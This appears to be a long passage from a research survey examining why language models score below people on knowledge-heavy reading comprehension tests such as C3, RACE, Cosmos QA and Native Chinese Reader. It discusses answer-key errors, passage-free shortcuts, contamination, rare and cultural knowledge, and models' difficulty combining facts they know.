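The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model will match the key. It is close to 1 for a sound question, however hard, and close to 0 for a wrongly keyed one, because better models increasingly choose the answer that is actually right. Land and Bikel fitted each question both ways and flagged the 874 of 19,164 for which d = 0 fitted better. GPT-5.4 combined assessments from several strong models and classified about 81% of the flagged questions as wrong or subjective, against 3% of the rest, so perhaps 6 or 7% of all the questions were faulty. These classifications are not an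 independent check by people.

The seven tests covered mathematics, science and the ranking of chatbot replies, not reading. The most relevant finding for reading tests is that test makers copy questions from older tests without checking them, so they copy the errors too. For example, MRCEval took questions from Cosmos QA, so it would also contain any wrong answer keys that came with them.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that, on a test of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, a few percent of wrong labels can determine the ranking of systems less than a point apart. Corrected keys also help detect memorisation. A model that had memorised the public answers would keep giving the wrong ones, so its accuracy on those questions should fall after the correction.

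Tests on whole books also have faults. The questions in NarrativeQA are about novels and film scripts, but the annotators wrote them from Wikipedia summaries. *L-Eval* (2023) reports questions whose main character never appears in the text given to the model. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) found enough noisy texts and flawed questions in NarrativeQA to release a corrected version of its literary part. The literary experts who compared answers for *LitSeg* (2026) were told not to trust the reference answers blindly.

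### RACE, C3, DREAM and Cosmos QA

Of the tests with a large share of knowledge questions, RACE has been checked the most often. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), annotators examined small samples from several tests. They found that 3.3% of one group of RACE questions were ambiguous, but found no ambiguous questions in another RACE group or in the MCTest and MCScript samples.

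*Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* describes a larger check, in which the AI company Imbue audited 11 multiple-choice tests, including RACE, OpenBookQA and Social IQa. Ten people rated each of 1,000 questions, and Imbue trained a model to predict their ratings. Staff also relabelled the questions that most language models had missed, and found 179 wrong answer keys across the public tests. On the RACE questions with the highest predicted quality, all the mid-2024 models scored close to 100%, and their accuracy fell as predicted quality declined.

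This suggests that faulty questions caused many of the remaining errors on RACE, but doesn't prove it. Imbue's quality score included how confident the raters were and how often they agreed, so a question that was merely difficult would also have scored low. The model that predicted quality was also weak, telling the better half of the questions from the worse half only 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

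No one appears to have published an audit of the answer keys for C3, DREAM or Cosmos QA, or to have repeated the cleaning of SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP with the models of late 2026. The closest thing for Cosmos QA is Huang and colleagues' analysis of 100 errors made by the model they built in 2019. They attributed 33% of the errors to choices that go against common sense, 30% to complicated passages, 19% to multi-step common-sense inference and 14% to questions where the right answer was that none of the other options was correct. They had no category for wrong answer keys. In one of their examples, two options could both be correct, and they ruled one out because it is unsafe to leave a baby alone at home. Another auditor might have called that question ambiguous.

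The scores put a rough limit on how many questions are faulty. People missed 12 of the 300 C3 questions they tried. Even if all 12 were faulty and people matched the key on half of all faulty questions, only about 24 questions, or 8%, would be faulty. On DREAM, Codex matched the key on 94.1% of questions in 2022, and on Cosmos QA the majority of human readers matched it on 94.0%. By the same reasoning, no more than about 12% of the questions in either test are likely to be faulty. The true share is probably much lower, because readers also get sound questions wrong.

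## Can models answer without understanding the passage?

Even a sound question with a correct answer key may not test reading. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) reports that a model that never saw the passages answered 57.3% of the questions correctly on RACE++, an extended version of RACE. Guessing would score 25%, and the same kind of model scored 85.0% with the passages. Researchers disagree about whether such results come from flaws in the test or from knowledge that people also have.

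### How shortcuts get into a test

Someone who writes a multiple-choice question can take the right answer from the passage but has to invent the wrong ones. Workers paid a fixed sum per question have little reason to spend long inventing them. Hurried writers fall back on habits, such as negating a true sentence or adding an option that nobody would believe. A model trained on thousands of these questions can learn the habits and use them as shortcuts, reaching the right answer without the understanding the test is meant to measure. Bowman and Dahl argue that a valid test must be free enough of such shortcuts that no system can come near human scores by using them.

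The problem is worse when the right and wrong options come from different writers. In HellaSwag, where the reader chooses how a short description continues, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) trained a fairly small model, T5, on the endings alone. It chose the right ending 72.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

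Careful recruitment of question writers reduces the number of questions that can be answered without the passage, but doesn't eliminate them. For a 2022 study of seven passage sources, Sugawara and colleagues gave 1,050 workers a reading test and let only 72 write questions, for about $15 an hour. The instructions included questions answerable without reading the passage as examples of bad work. DeBERTa xlarge still answered 43.6% of the clearest questions correctly without the passages.

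Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than the difference in comprehension. Suppose a reader understands the passage well enough to answer a share u of the questions, and gets a share g of the rest right by other means. The score is then u + (1 − u)g. If g is the same for people (H) and the model (M), the gap is

H − M = (1 − g)(u_H − u_M)

With four options and pure guessing, g is 25%, and a 20-point difference in comprehension produces a 15-point gap in scores. If g is 57.3%, the gap is only 8.5 points. The gap shrinks further if only the model can use the shortcut. Declerck and colleagues believe this is common, because systems can find accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, while people cannot. The formula is crude, since understanding is a matter of degree, but it shows why a small gap in scores on a test full of shortcuts is weak evidence of a small gap in comprehension.

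### Withholding the passage

A partial-input test measures how well a model answers when some of the text is hidden. Researchers first score the model on complete questions, then hide the passage, the question or both and score it again. They compare the new score with chance and with the original score. They can hide the text only at test time, or train a new model without it. Researchers usually find more shortcuts with the second method, because the model learns to use them during training.

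Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran such tests on five collections of reading questions. They gave the networks mismatched passages or questions instead of blanks, to keep the form of the input unchanged. In one collection, the Children's Book Test, the reader gets 20 sentences of a story and chooses the word missing from the next sentence from ten candidates. When the missing word was a preposition, a network scored 56.9% without the story and 55.2% with it. The network evidently got most of the information it could use from the grammar of the sentence.

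Background knowledge may help models answer news questions that ask for a missing name. In Who-did-What, a network that saw the article but not the question scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% when it saw both and roughly 29% by chance. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN test replaces names with codes, which makes such facts useless. The score there fell from 77.8% with both to 25.6% without the article and 38.3% without the question.

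The next large study, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019), ran a large BERT model on ten tests. The table combines some of its results with those of the other studies. All these models are now outdated.

| Test | Year | Model | Tested by | Chance | Options only | No passage | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
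| SQuAD (F1) | 2018 | QANet | Kaushik and Lipton | near 0 | – | 4.0 | 79.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 2018 | Gated Attention Reader | Kaushik and Lipton | 10 | – | 50.6 | 74.9 |
| MCTest | 2019 | BERT-large | Sugawara and colleagues | 25 | 35.3 | 32.5 | 87.8 |
| RACE | 2019 | BERT-large | Sugawara and colleagues | 25 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 68.8 |
| Seven sources | 2022 | DeBERTa xlarge | Sugawara and colleagues | 25 | 32.8 | 43.6 | 84.3 |
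| RACE++ | 2022 | ELECTRA-large | Liusie and colleagues | 25 | – | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| ReClor | 2022 | ELECTRA-large | Liusie and colleagues | 25 | – | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Cosmos QA | 2022 | ELECTRA-large | Liusie and colleagues | 25 | – | 68.5 | 84.5 |

ELECTRA did better than BERT without passages partly because Liusie and colleagues trained it without passages. The subject matter also seems to have made a difference. MCTest's stories are about invented characters, and BERT scored barely above chance without the stories. Cosmos QA is about everyday life, and ELECTRA kept almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing when it had no passage.

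A low score can also come mostly from guessing. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports results on English exams at several levels. At the intermediate level, B1, a system scored 90.4% with the passage and 50.4% without it. At the advanced level, C1, it scored 56.9% and 51.4%, so the passage added only 5.5 points. People who pass a C1 exam presumably gain much more from the passages.

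### Scrambled words and misleading sentences

In their 2019 study, Sugawara and colleagues also scrambled the passages. On RACE, shuffling the order of the sentences lowered BERT's accuracy from 68.8% to 66.8%. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered it to 59.7%, and shuffling all the words in the passage lowered it to 51.7%. In one example, scrambling made a passage about a teacher named Chris Ulmer meaningless, but BERT still chose the correct answer, that he praises his students one by one.

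To find out whether people could also answer questions with the words shuffled, the researchers took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly with the normal text. They judged that a person could solve 30% of them after all the words were shuffled, while BERT solved 75%. The sample is small and favours BERT, because it includes only questions BERT had already got right. Even so, BERT must have used clues that people would not have noticed or trusted.

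Removing information from a passage, such as its word order, can show that a question does not require a particular skill, but not that it does. If one model fails without word order, another might still succeed. A model that succeeds without word order may still use it when reading a normal passage.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models on SQuAD passages with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence said that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

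The average F1 of 16 models fell from 75 to 36, while people's fell from 92.6 to 79.5. The gap grew from about 18 points to about 43. Much of the human decline came from the scoring, which counted each reader's worst result over several versions of the passage. A single careless mistake could therefore lower the score. When people saw only one version, chosen at random, they scored 89.2. The models of 2017 had been relying on resemblance, as later models did with C3's plausible distractors, and the ordinary SQuAD score had not revealed this.

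### What newer models do with the options alone

More recent checks show models only the answer options, mostly from science and general-knowledge tests, which have no passage. Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave four open models, including Llama 2, a few solved examples and then only the options from ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest model reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

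*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the check with 12 stronger models. On ARC, all scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7%. The 2019 BERT scored only 29.9% on ARC's options. The two runs used different samples and methods, but we would expect this increase if knowledge helps, because GPT-5 had no special training on the test's options.

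Writing out intermediate steps significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Most models also scored far higher with the question than without it, so they were not just using the options. The exceptions were a few models on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. They scored about the same with or without the question when they answered directly, but the question made a clear difference when they wrote out steps first.

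These checks do not cover C3 or RACE, and their newest models date from 2025. The results still make it likely that current models would also score well above chance on those two tests without the passages. But such scores would not show that the models fail to read the passages when they have them.

### Knowledge or artefact?

A good guess on a knowledge-heavy test can be a legitimate use of background knowledge. One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone who knows English names, including a person taking the exam, can rule out David. Such tests are supposed to require this kind of general world knowledge.

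Liusie and colleagues measured how far a model can narrow down the options in this way. From the probabilities P(y) that it gives to the options without the passage, they calculate the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and convert it into an effective number of options:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

If the model assigns zero probability to David and equal probability to the other three names, N is 3. If it assigns equal probability to all four names, N is 4, and if it assigns all the probability to one name, N is 1.

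They then gave three graduate students the 100 questions the model was most certain about and the 100 it was least certain about, without the passages. On the first group, the students got 91.7% right and the model got 99.0%. On the second, the students got 31.7% and the model got 24.3%. Over both groups, the students and the model each averaged 61.7%. The questions are not a random sample, and three graduate students are not typical exam candidates. Still, this is the best evidence that knowledge explains much of what models can do without the passage, since the students had not trained on thousands of RACE++ questions.

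A second check is to try the model on another test, where world knowledge should still help but the habits of one group of question writers should not. The ELECTRA model trained on RACE++ without passages scored 54.0% on Cosmos QA without passages, compared with 68.5% for the one trained on Cosmos QA itself, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing carried over. Only about two fifths carried over from Cosmos QA to RACE++. The part that carries over is probably not all knowledge, because writers of different tests may share some habits. The part that is lost probably includes some knowledge, because practice on everyday stories may teach a model facts that exam passages don't.

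In the 2024 study, the small T5, which has much less knowledge than the larger models, was trained on the answer options alone. It stayed close to chance on ARC but did very well on HellaSwag, where the options clearly contained statistical patterns it could use. Balepur and colleagues concluded that the larger models' success on ARC came from their pretraining and not from such patterns.

Reasoning models provide more direct evidence because they write out how they reached an answer. In the 2025 study of 12 models, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 of these explanations for ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed a question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option, but only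 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. A model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer, but these passed several consistency checks.

Editing the answer options can show how a model answered a particular question. One question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is an equally good answer, the model no longer chose the correct option.

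*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. If the majority picks the right answer but the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one, the check reports a shortcut. GPT-5 and humans agreed on whether the two questions matched in 82% of cases. The check can still mistake knowledge for a shortcut, because if only one option is true, a reader who knows the facts can choose it with no idea what the question was.

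A model can sometimes answer a question from knowledge alone, and whether that is a flaw in the question depends on the test's purpose. A language exam should measure how well candidates read, so Liusie and colleagues suggest that exam makers review any question that a model can answer without the passage. In a test of prior knowledge, such a question may still measure some of the intended knowledge. These questions become a problem when researchers treat a high score as proof that a model combined its knowledge with the text.

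### Questions that a model has already seen

A model can also answer without the passage if its training data included the test's questions or passages, which is called contamination. Popular tests are on the web, often with their answers, and developers collect much of their training text there. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-3's training data contained 45% of RACE's test set.

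A model does not necessarily memorise a test that appears in its training data. GPT-3 scored at most 57.2% on the middle-school RACE questions in Robinson and colleagues' comparison, so it had hardly memorised the answers. Training on a question with its answer supplies the answer directly, while training on the passage alone gives the model some familiarity with the story. Memorisation can be much stronger for famous novels, which appear on the web in many copies and summaries.

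Contamination can also be indirect. The answer options in SWAG, an earlier test that resembles HellaSwag, came from a language model trained on a large collection of books, and BERT was trained on the same collection. In the 2019 study by Sugawara and colleagues, BERT scored 85.4% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88.0%. It still scored 74.9% when the researchers removed the opening sentence from both the training and test questions. They suspected that the shared books had given BERT an unfair advantage.

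Researchers outside a company usually can't inspect its training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has memorized test questions. Balepur and colleagues (2024) showed four models questions with four blank options, or with the right answer printed four times, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do better than chance, and the models hardly ever did. This rules out memory of the letter but not of the answer's wording, because a model that remembered only the wording would have failed too.

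*BenchMarker* uses web search instead. It searches for each question together with its answer, and GPT-5 checks whether the question appears in the results. A page that only states the relevant fact does not count. The search found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This is probably an underestimate, because the method missed many copies that people found by hand. Across the 12 tests audited, models tended to score higher on questions that were online. Memorisation could explain this, but questions that circulate widely may also be easier.

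The surest way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to use a text that did not exist when the model was trained. For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), paid writers wrote documents about invented people, places and events, with questions about them. Most of the material was held back at first and was planned for release in stages, so that each new batch would be unseen. A model cannot get the name of an invented mayor from memory or from knowledge of the real world. Models generally scored lower on *RepLiQA* than on TriviaQA, which asks about real facts and uses documents from the web.

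Part of that difference may arise because the *RepLiQA* documents deliberately leave some questions unanswered. Using invented facts also removes both contamination and the legitimate subject knowledge that a reader of real news would use. Much general world knowledge still applies, though, because people in invented stories can still queue for tickets and visit their parents at New Year. A new test of prior knowledge could therefore use invented stories and still ask the kind of question that made C3 hard.

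## Do models lack the background knowledge?

The simplest explanation for a model's wrong answer to a knowledge-heavy question is that it lacked the relevant knowledge. If this explains the gap, giving a model the missing knowledge should raise its score to the human level, and the gap should be widest on subjects that training texts rarely cover. The evidence partly supports both predictions. Models know much less about rare and local subjects than about common ones. When researchers supply the relevant facts, models answer more questions correctly but still make some errors.

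### Facts from a database

Before large pretrained models, researchers tried to supply knowledge from databases of facts. Sun and colleagues did this in their 2018 project on English, which included the question about Frederick Sanger and proteins. They broke each text into triples of subject, predicate and object, and a search program looked up related facts for each part in an outside database. For "the sequence of amino acids", it found the missing fact, an entry connecting amino acids to protein.

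The network represented every phrase as a vector of numbers. To add the retrieved facts, the researchers changed the vector of a phrase e to

v′ₑ = vₑ + Σ (v_p + v_a)/2

The sum is over the retrieved facts, each made up of the phrase itself, a predicate p and another phrase a. The new vector for "the sequence of amino acids" therefore includes some information about "protein" and matches the question better.

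Sun and colleagues tried four databases, one at a time, on two networks. The best database raised the weaker network's score from 49.4% to 53.5%, but raised the stronger network's score only from 63.6% to 64.3%. A gain of 0.7 points on about 5,100 questions could be due to chance. Some of the retrieved facts were also wrong for the context. A search for "Louisiana" returned a company as well as the state, and the system had no way to choose between them.

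Larger pretraining helped much more on C3, where by 2021 it had raised fine-tuned models' scores about 22 points above BERT's. The two tests differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The larger gain does not prove that the earlier models mainly lacked facts, because pretraining also improves a model's command of language and its ability to combine information.

### Rare facts

A model learns a fact much more reliably if many of its pretraining documents mention it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how many documents mention a fact by counting those that contain both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. This measure is rough, because in a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another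 27% contained something relevant.

The models had to answer from memory, without a passage. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

Kandpal and colleagues argue that questions about rare facts are not simply harder, because people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This comparison is weak, since those people could read the Wikipedia text and the models could not. The researchers got better evidence by training one model on a large collection of web text and another on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. Removing the documents made little difference for rare facts, because the first model already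 did poorly on those questions.

Accuracy on rare facts rose by about the same amount each time model size grew by a given factor. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, some 5,700 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. They also doubted that more web text would help much, because different collections tend to cover the same facts. The document counts from five collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another.

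Other studies found the same pattern in different models. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2 became steadily less accurate as the subjects became more obscure. *CLADE* (2026) reports that a small open model's odds of getting a fact about a drug right were 3.7 times higher when the drug's Wikipedia article named the exact answer. An article that named only the broader family of diseases gave no such advantage.

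Open models still get many rare facts wrong. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. The paper counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even for the tenth of subjects with the most page views, the share was at least 58% for every model.

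Larger models still get more facts right, but the gains are slow. When Google's Gemma 4 went from 12 billion to 31 billion parameters, the share of facts it got right rose from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. If each further increase of about 2.6 times in size added the same number of points, a model would need between 100 trillion and a quadrillion parameters to get 80% of the facts right. That is close to the 2022 estimate, although two models are far too few for a reliable forecast.

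Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack these facts rather than just failing to retrieve them. For 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, the right answer did not appear in any of the eight replies. Letting the smaller Gemma model reason before answering raised the share of facts it knew by only 2.5 points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. This is good evidence about recall, but a reading test is easier because the passage may remind the model of a fact, as the word "laundry" did for the people in Bransford and Johnson's experiment, and a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options.

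### What search adds

Models need to remember less when they are given a relevant text. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy then depended much less on how many training documents were relevant to the question. *NanoKnow* (2026) confirms this with nanochat, a small model. Without a text, nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in its training data as on questions whose answers were rare. With a supporting text, the difference was much smaller, especially on SQuAD.

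Searching the web is less reliable because the model must first work out what to look for. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models explain internet memes, a task that also requires vision. All of them covered the visible content better than the background knowledge. Searches guided by the names of characters and works raised the share of complete explanations by only 3.6 to 7.4 points in the four models that the researchers compared most closely.

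Search can also find only what somebody has written down. In the train-ticket dialogue, the clue is that a man who says "you and my dad" is probably talking to his mother. A web page might explain this, but a model that could identify it as the thing to look up would have almost solved the question already.

### Facts that people know and models do not

A missing fact widens the gap only if people know it. Aijaz and colleagues did not test people, and most readers would not know most of those Arabic facts either. On many factual tests, models do better than nearly everyone. For example, few people could match DeepSeek-V3's score across all the academic subjects in MMLU. Missing facts of this kind could not have caused much of the gap on C3, because hardly any of its questions need domain-specific knowledge.

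Models seem more likely to lack everyday knowledge, but by 2021 a fine-tuned model had nearly matched people on Cosmos QA, which tests it. Large collections of text evidently contain enough of this knowledge, directly or indirectly, for a model to answer most questions that need it.

The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for knowledge that a group of people shares but training texts seldom record. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), similarly reports that larger models have improved average performance, but that failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

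### Native Chinese Reader

Classical Chinese is a good test of this version of the hypothesis, because Chinese pupils study it for years while a model's training text is mostly modern. *Native Chinese Reader* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) contains 20,477 multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school materials. The texts average 1,024 characters, about nine times the length of those in C3, and roughly a quarter are in classical Chinese. Many questions also require cultural knowledge. For one poem by Li Yu, the reader has to know that the moon and autumn stand for sadness and that the poet was a captured emperor.

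Thirty second-year university students, all native speakers who had not taken a Chinese course for two years, scored 79.17% on a sample of 120 questions. The best model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned scored 50.21%, which was 29.0 points lower than the students. They also held a three-month competition with 141 teams, and the winning system scored 59.85%, or 19.3 points lower than the students. It combined a model pretrained on a company's own large text collection with a program that selected the relevant parts of each document.

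The table shows the results by type of text and question. The gaps are for the winning system and use the unrounded scores.

| Accuracy (%) | People | Best fine-tuned model | Winning system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern texts | 74.9 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 13.4 |
| Classical texts except poetry | 86.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 29.6 |
| Poetry | 91.7 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 49.9 |
| Questions on word meaning | 90.5 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 32.1 |
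| Questions on the whole text | 79.8 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| Questions that require reasoning | 71.8 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 5.9 |
| Questions on feeling or attitude | 63.3 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 12.1 |

The 50-point gap on poetry is very uncertain because the human score probably comes from very few questions. The human percentages are consistent with a sample of 77 questions on modern texts, 39 on classical prose and 4 on poetry, each answered by three students. The result for classical prose is better supported. Text length can't explain it, because the classical texts are less than half as long as the modern ones. Examiners may ask easier questions about classical texts, often about the meaning of a word, which would help explain the students' higher scores but not the models' lower ones.

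Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model after removing most of the classical texts and their questions from the training set. Its accuracy on classical prose fell from 38.7% to 29.7%, which is not far above chance, and its accuracy on poetry fell from 35.8% to 28.4%. Accuracy on modern texts stayed at about 50%. This fits the prediction that models do worst where they have had little relevant text to learn from.

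The missing knowledge seems to have been largely linguistic. The gap was widest on word meaning. In classical Chinese, for example, the character for "east" can also mean "advance eastward". The gap was narrowest on questions that require reasoning, although these often draw on Chinese history and culture. C3 reported a similar result in 2019, with models trailing people at least as far on linguistic knowledge as on common sense.

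No scores for current models on the same test seem to be available, but newer models have a good deal of knowledge about traditional Chinese culture. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 629 questions without passages and switched off web search and extended reasoning. Nine scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5.1 scored 89.7%.

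Short answers were much harder to get right, with scores from 20.7% for GPT-5.1 to 82.8% for the Chinese model Kimi-K2. Both Chinese and American models had trouble with poetry and historical figures. Half the models could not identify a general from a line of verse comparing his achievements with those of two others. There were only 29 short-answer questions, and the marking was strict enough that one answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as wrong because it was too brief. Chinese models led American ones by 16.4 points on these questions, possibly because they were trained on more Chinese text, but Liu and colleagues could not check this.

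### Local customs

Multiple-choice tests can hide a lack of cultural knowledge. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions with native speakers of Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria. One is about what it means for a family when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Eight models answered the questions by choosing from four options. For 59 of the questions, they also explained the answer in their own words.

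Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. The wrong options were probably too easy to eliminate. One Igbo proverb says that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. A reader who knows nothing about the Igbo could reject the wrong option that says everyone must get an equal portion "to promote absolute egalitarianism".

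Poor command of Igbo was not the main reason for the bad explanations. For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy was not significantly higher when the questions were in English. Gemini did better in Igbo, with an average accuracy rating of 0.78 out of 2, compared with 0.24 in English. It seems to have had some knowledge that it did not show when questioned in English. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a single expert marked the explanations, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

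*CultureForest* (2026) covers customs in 53 countries and regions. Its 5,378 questions describe a situation, such as a business meeting, and ask what behaviour would be appropriate. Each question depends on three customs, and only one of the four options follows all three. The leading models scored above 90% when they could compare the options, but between 25% and 53% when they had to judge each option separately and get all four right.

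Most of this drop could come from the stricter scoring. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). That is close to GPT-5.2's score of 53.3%, so the model may have known considerably more than its score suggests.

Results also varied widely by region. In the stricter format, GPT-5.2 scored 46 points higher on its best region than on its worst. With about 100 questions per region, chance could produce a difference of about 20 points. The rest may reflect less training text about some regions, or harder questions. On *NARU* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test on long Japanese videos that also requires vision, three Gemini models scored about 11 points lower on cultural questions than on questions about the story. The Igbo test and *CultureForest* report no scores for human test-takers, so they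 show where models are weak but do not measure the gap between models and human readers.

### When researchers supply the missing knowledge

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to give a model the knowledge and ask again. Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, did this with 200 financial problems that each need a single formula. In one, a fund grows from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan in three years, and the question is its annual growth rate. The problem also mentions irrelevant figures, such as a dividend yield. The model has to recall the formula, pick the right numbers from the text and calculate:

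growth rate = (67,000 / 50,000)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 10.2%

The researchers first gave the models only the problem, then added the names and values of the variables, and finally added the formula. To keep the comparison fair, they padded the shorter prompts with irrelevant information.

| Accuracy (%) | Problem only | With variables | With variables and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 72.4 | 85.9 |
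| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 80.5 | 92.5 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for success, because GPT-4o still got 7.5% of the problems wrong when given the variables, their values and the formula. Their figures may overstate the role of missing knowledge, since a model can find the values by reading the problem. Only the formula is clearly prior knowledge, and supplying it accounted for 12 of the 28 points GPT-4o gained. But the names of the variables may have hinted at the formula, so knowledge could have contributed more than 12 points.

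The researchers then tested 18 models on 9,782 harder problems. When a model made a mistake, a second model supplied the knowledge the first seemed to lack, and the first tried again. If it then answered correctly, or went wrong only at a later step, the researchers counted the original mistake as missing knowledge. If it failed at the same step, they counted the mistake as weak reasoning. This method can overcount missing knowledge, because the added information may only remind a model of something it already knew. For example, one model was told that monthly payments require a monthly interest rate, which it may well have known and overlooked.

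The best models differed little in knowledge by this measure. GPT-4o scored 90% on knowledge and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96%, but their accuracy was 69% and 88%, respectively. The two scales are not directly comparable, because a missing fact that causes ten wrong answers counts only once in the knowledge score. Still, GPT-4o's extra errors probably did not all come from missing facts.

*CultureForest* reports similar results for customs. Models generally did better on questions where they already knew most of the relevant customs, and putting all three customs in the prompt raised their scores further. But among the leading models compared, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy even though it knew the smallest share of the customs. In the Qwen3.5 family, the benefit of supplying the customs grew with model size at first and then levelled off, and the larger models still made mistakes about customs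 stated in the prompt.

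## Do models have the knowledge but fail to reason with it?

If a prompt describes a custom and the model still gets it wrong, the model can't be lacking that knowledge. The rival hypothesis is that models have most of the knowledge they need but reason badly with it. To test this, researchers ask a model for a fact, then ask a question that depends on that fact, and count how often only the first answer is right. By this test, weak reasoning causes many errors in models that have to answer immediately. Models that write out intermediate steps make fewer of these errors, and there is little evidence of a permanent limit.

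### Two facts and one question

Suppose a model correctly says that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971. Someone then asks when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, and the model gives another year. It had both facts but did not combine them. In 2022, Press and colleagues documented this failure in GPT-3 models, with questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. As a ratio, it is

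compositionality gap = (both steps right, combined question wrong) / (both steps right)

If a model knows both facts for 80 books but gets the combined question wrong for 32 of them, the ratio is 40%. The ratio compares the model's answers to the combined questions with its own knowledge of the separate facts, not with people's answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the ratio in newer models. They used 100 examples of each of four tasks: finding the birth year of a book's author, the capital of the country a park is in, the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and twice a number plus 200. The ratio fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion, so bigger models combined facts better. Most of that improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the ratio did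 not fall between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary models of the same generation. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 41% for V3 to 31% for R1, and OpenAI's fell from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the second comparison, because OpenAI does not disclose how its models work, and GPT-4o and o4-mini may both be able to use outside tools.

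These percentages probably include some cases in which the model failed to work out what the task was. The prompts showed ten solved examples and, in the main experiment, no instructions. A model that sees book titles next to years, for example, has to infer that the years are the authors' birth years and not publication dates. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports lower failure rates, of at most 18%, on two-step questions in several languages when the model had answered both sub-questions correctly.

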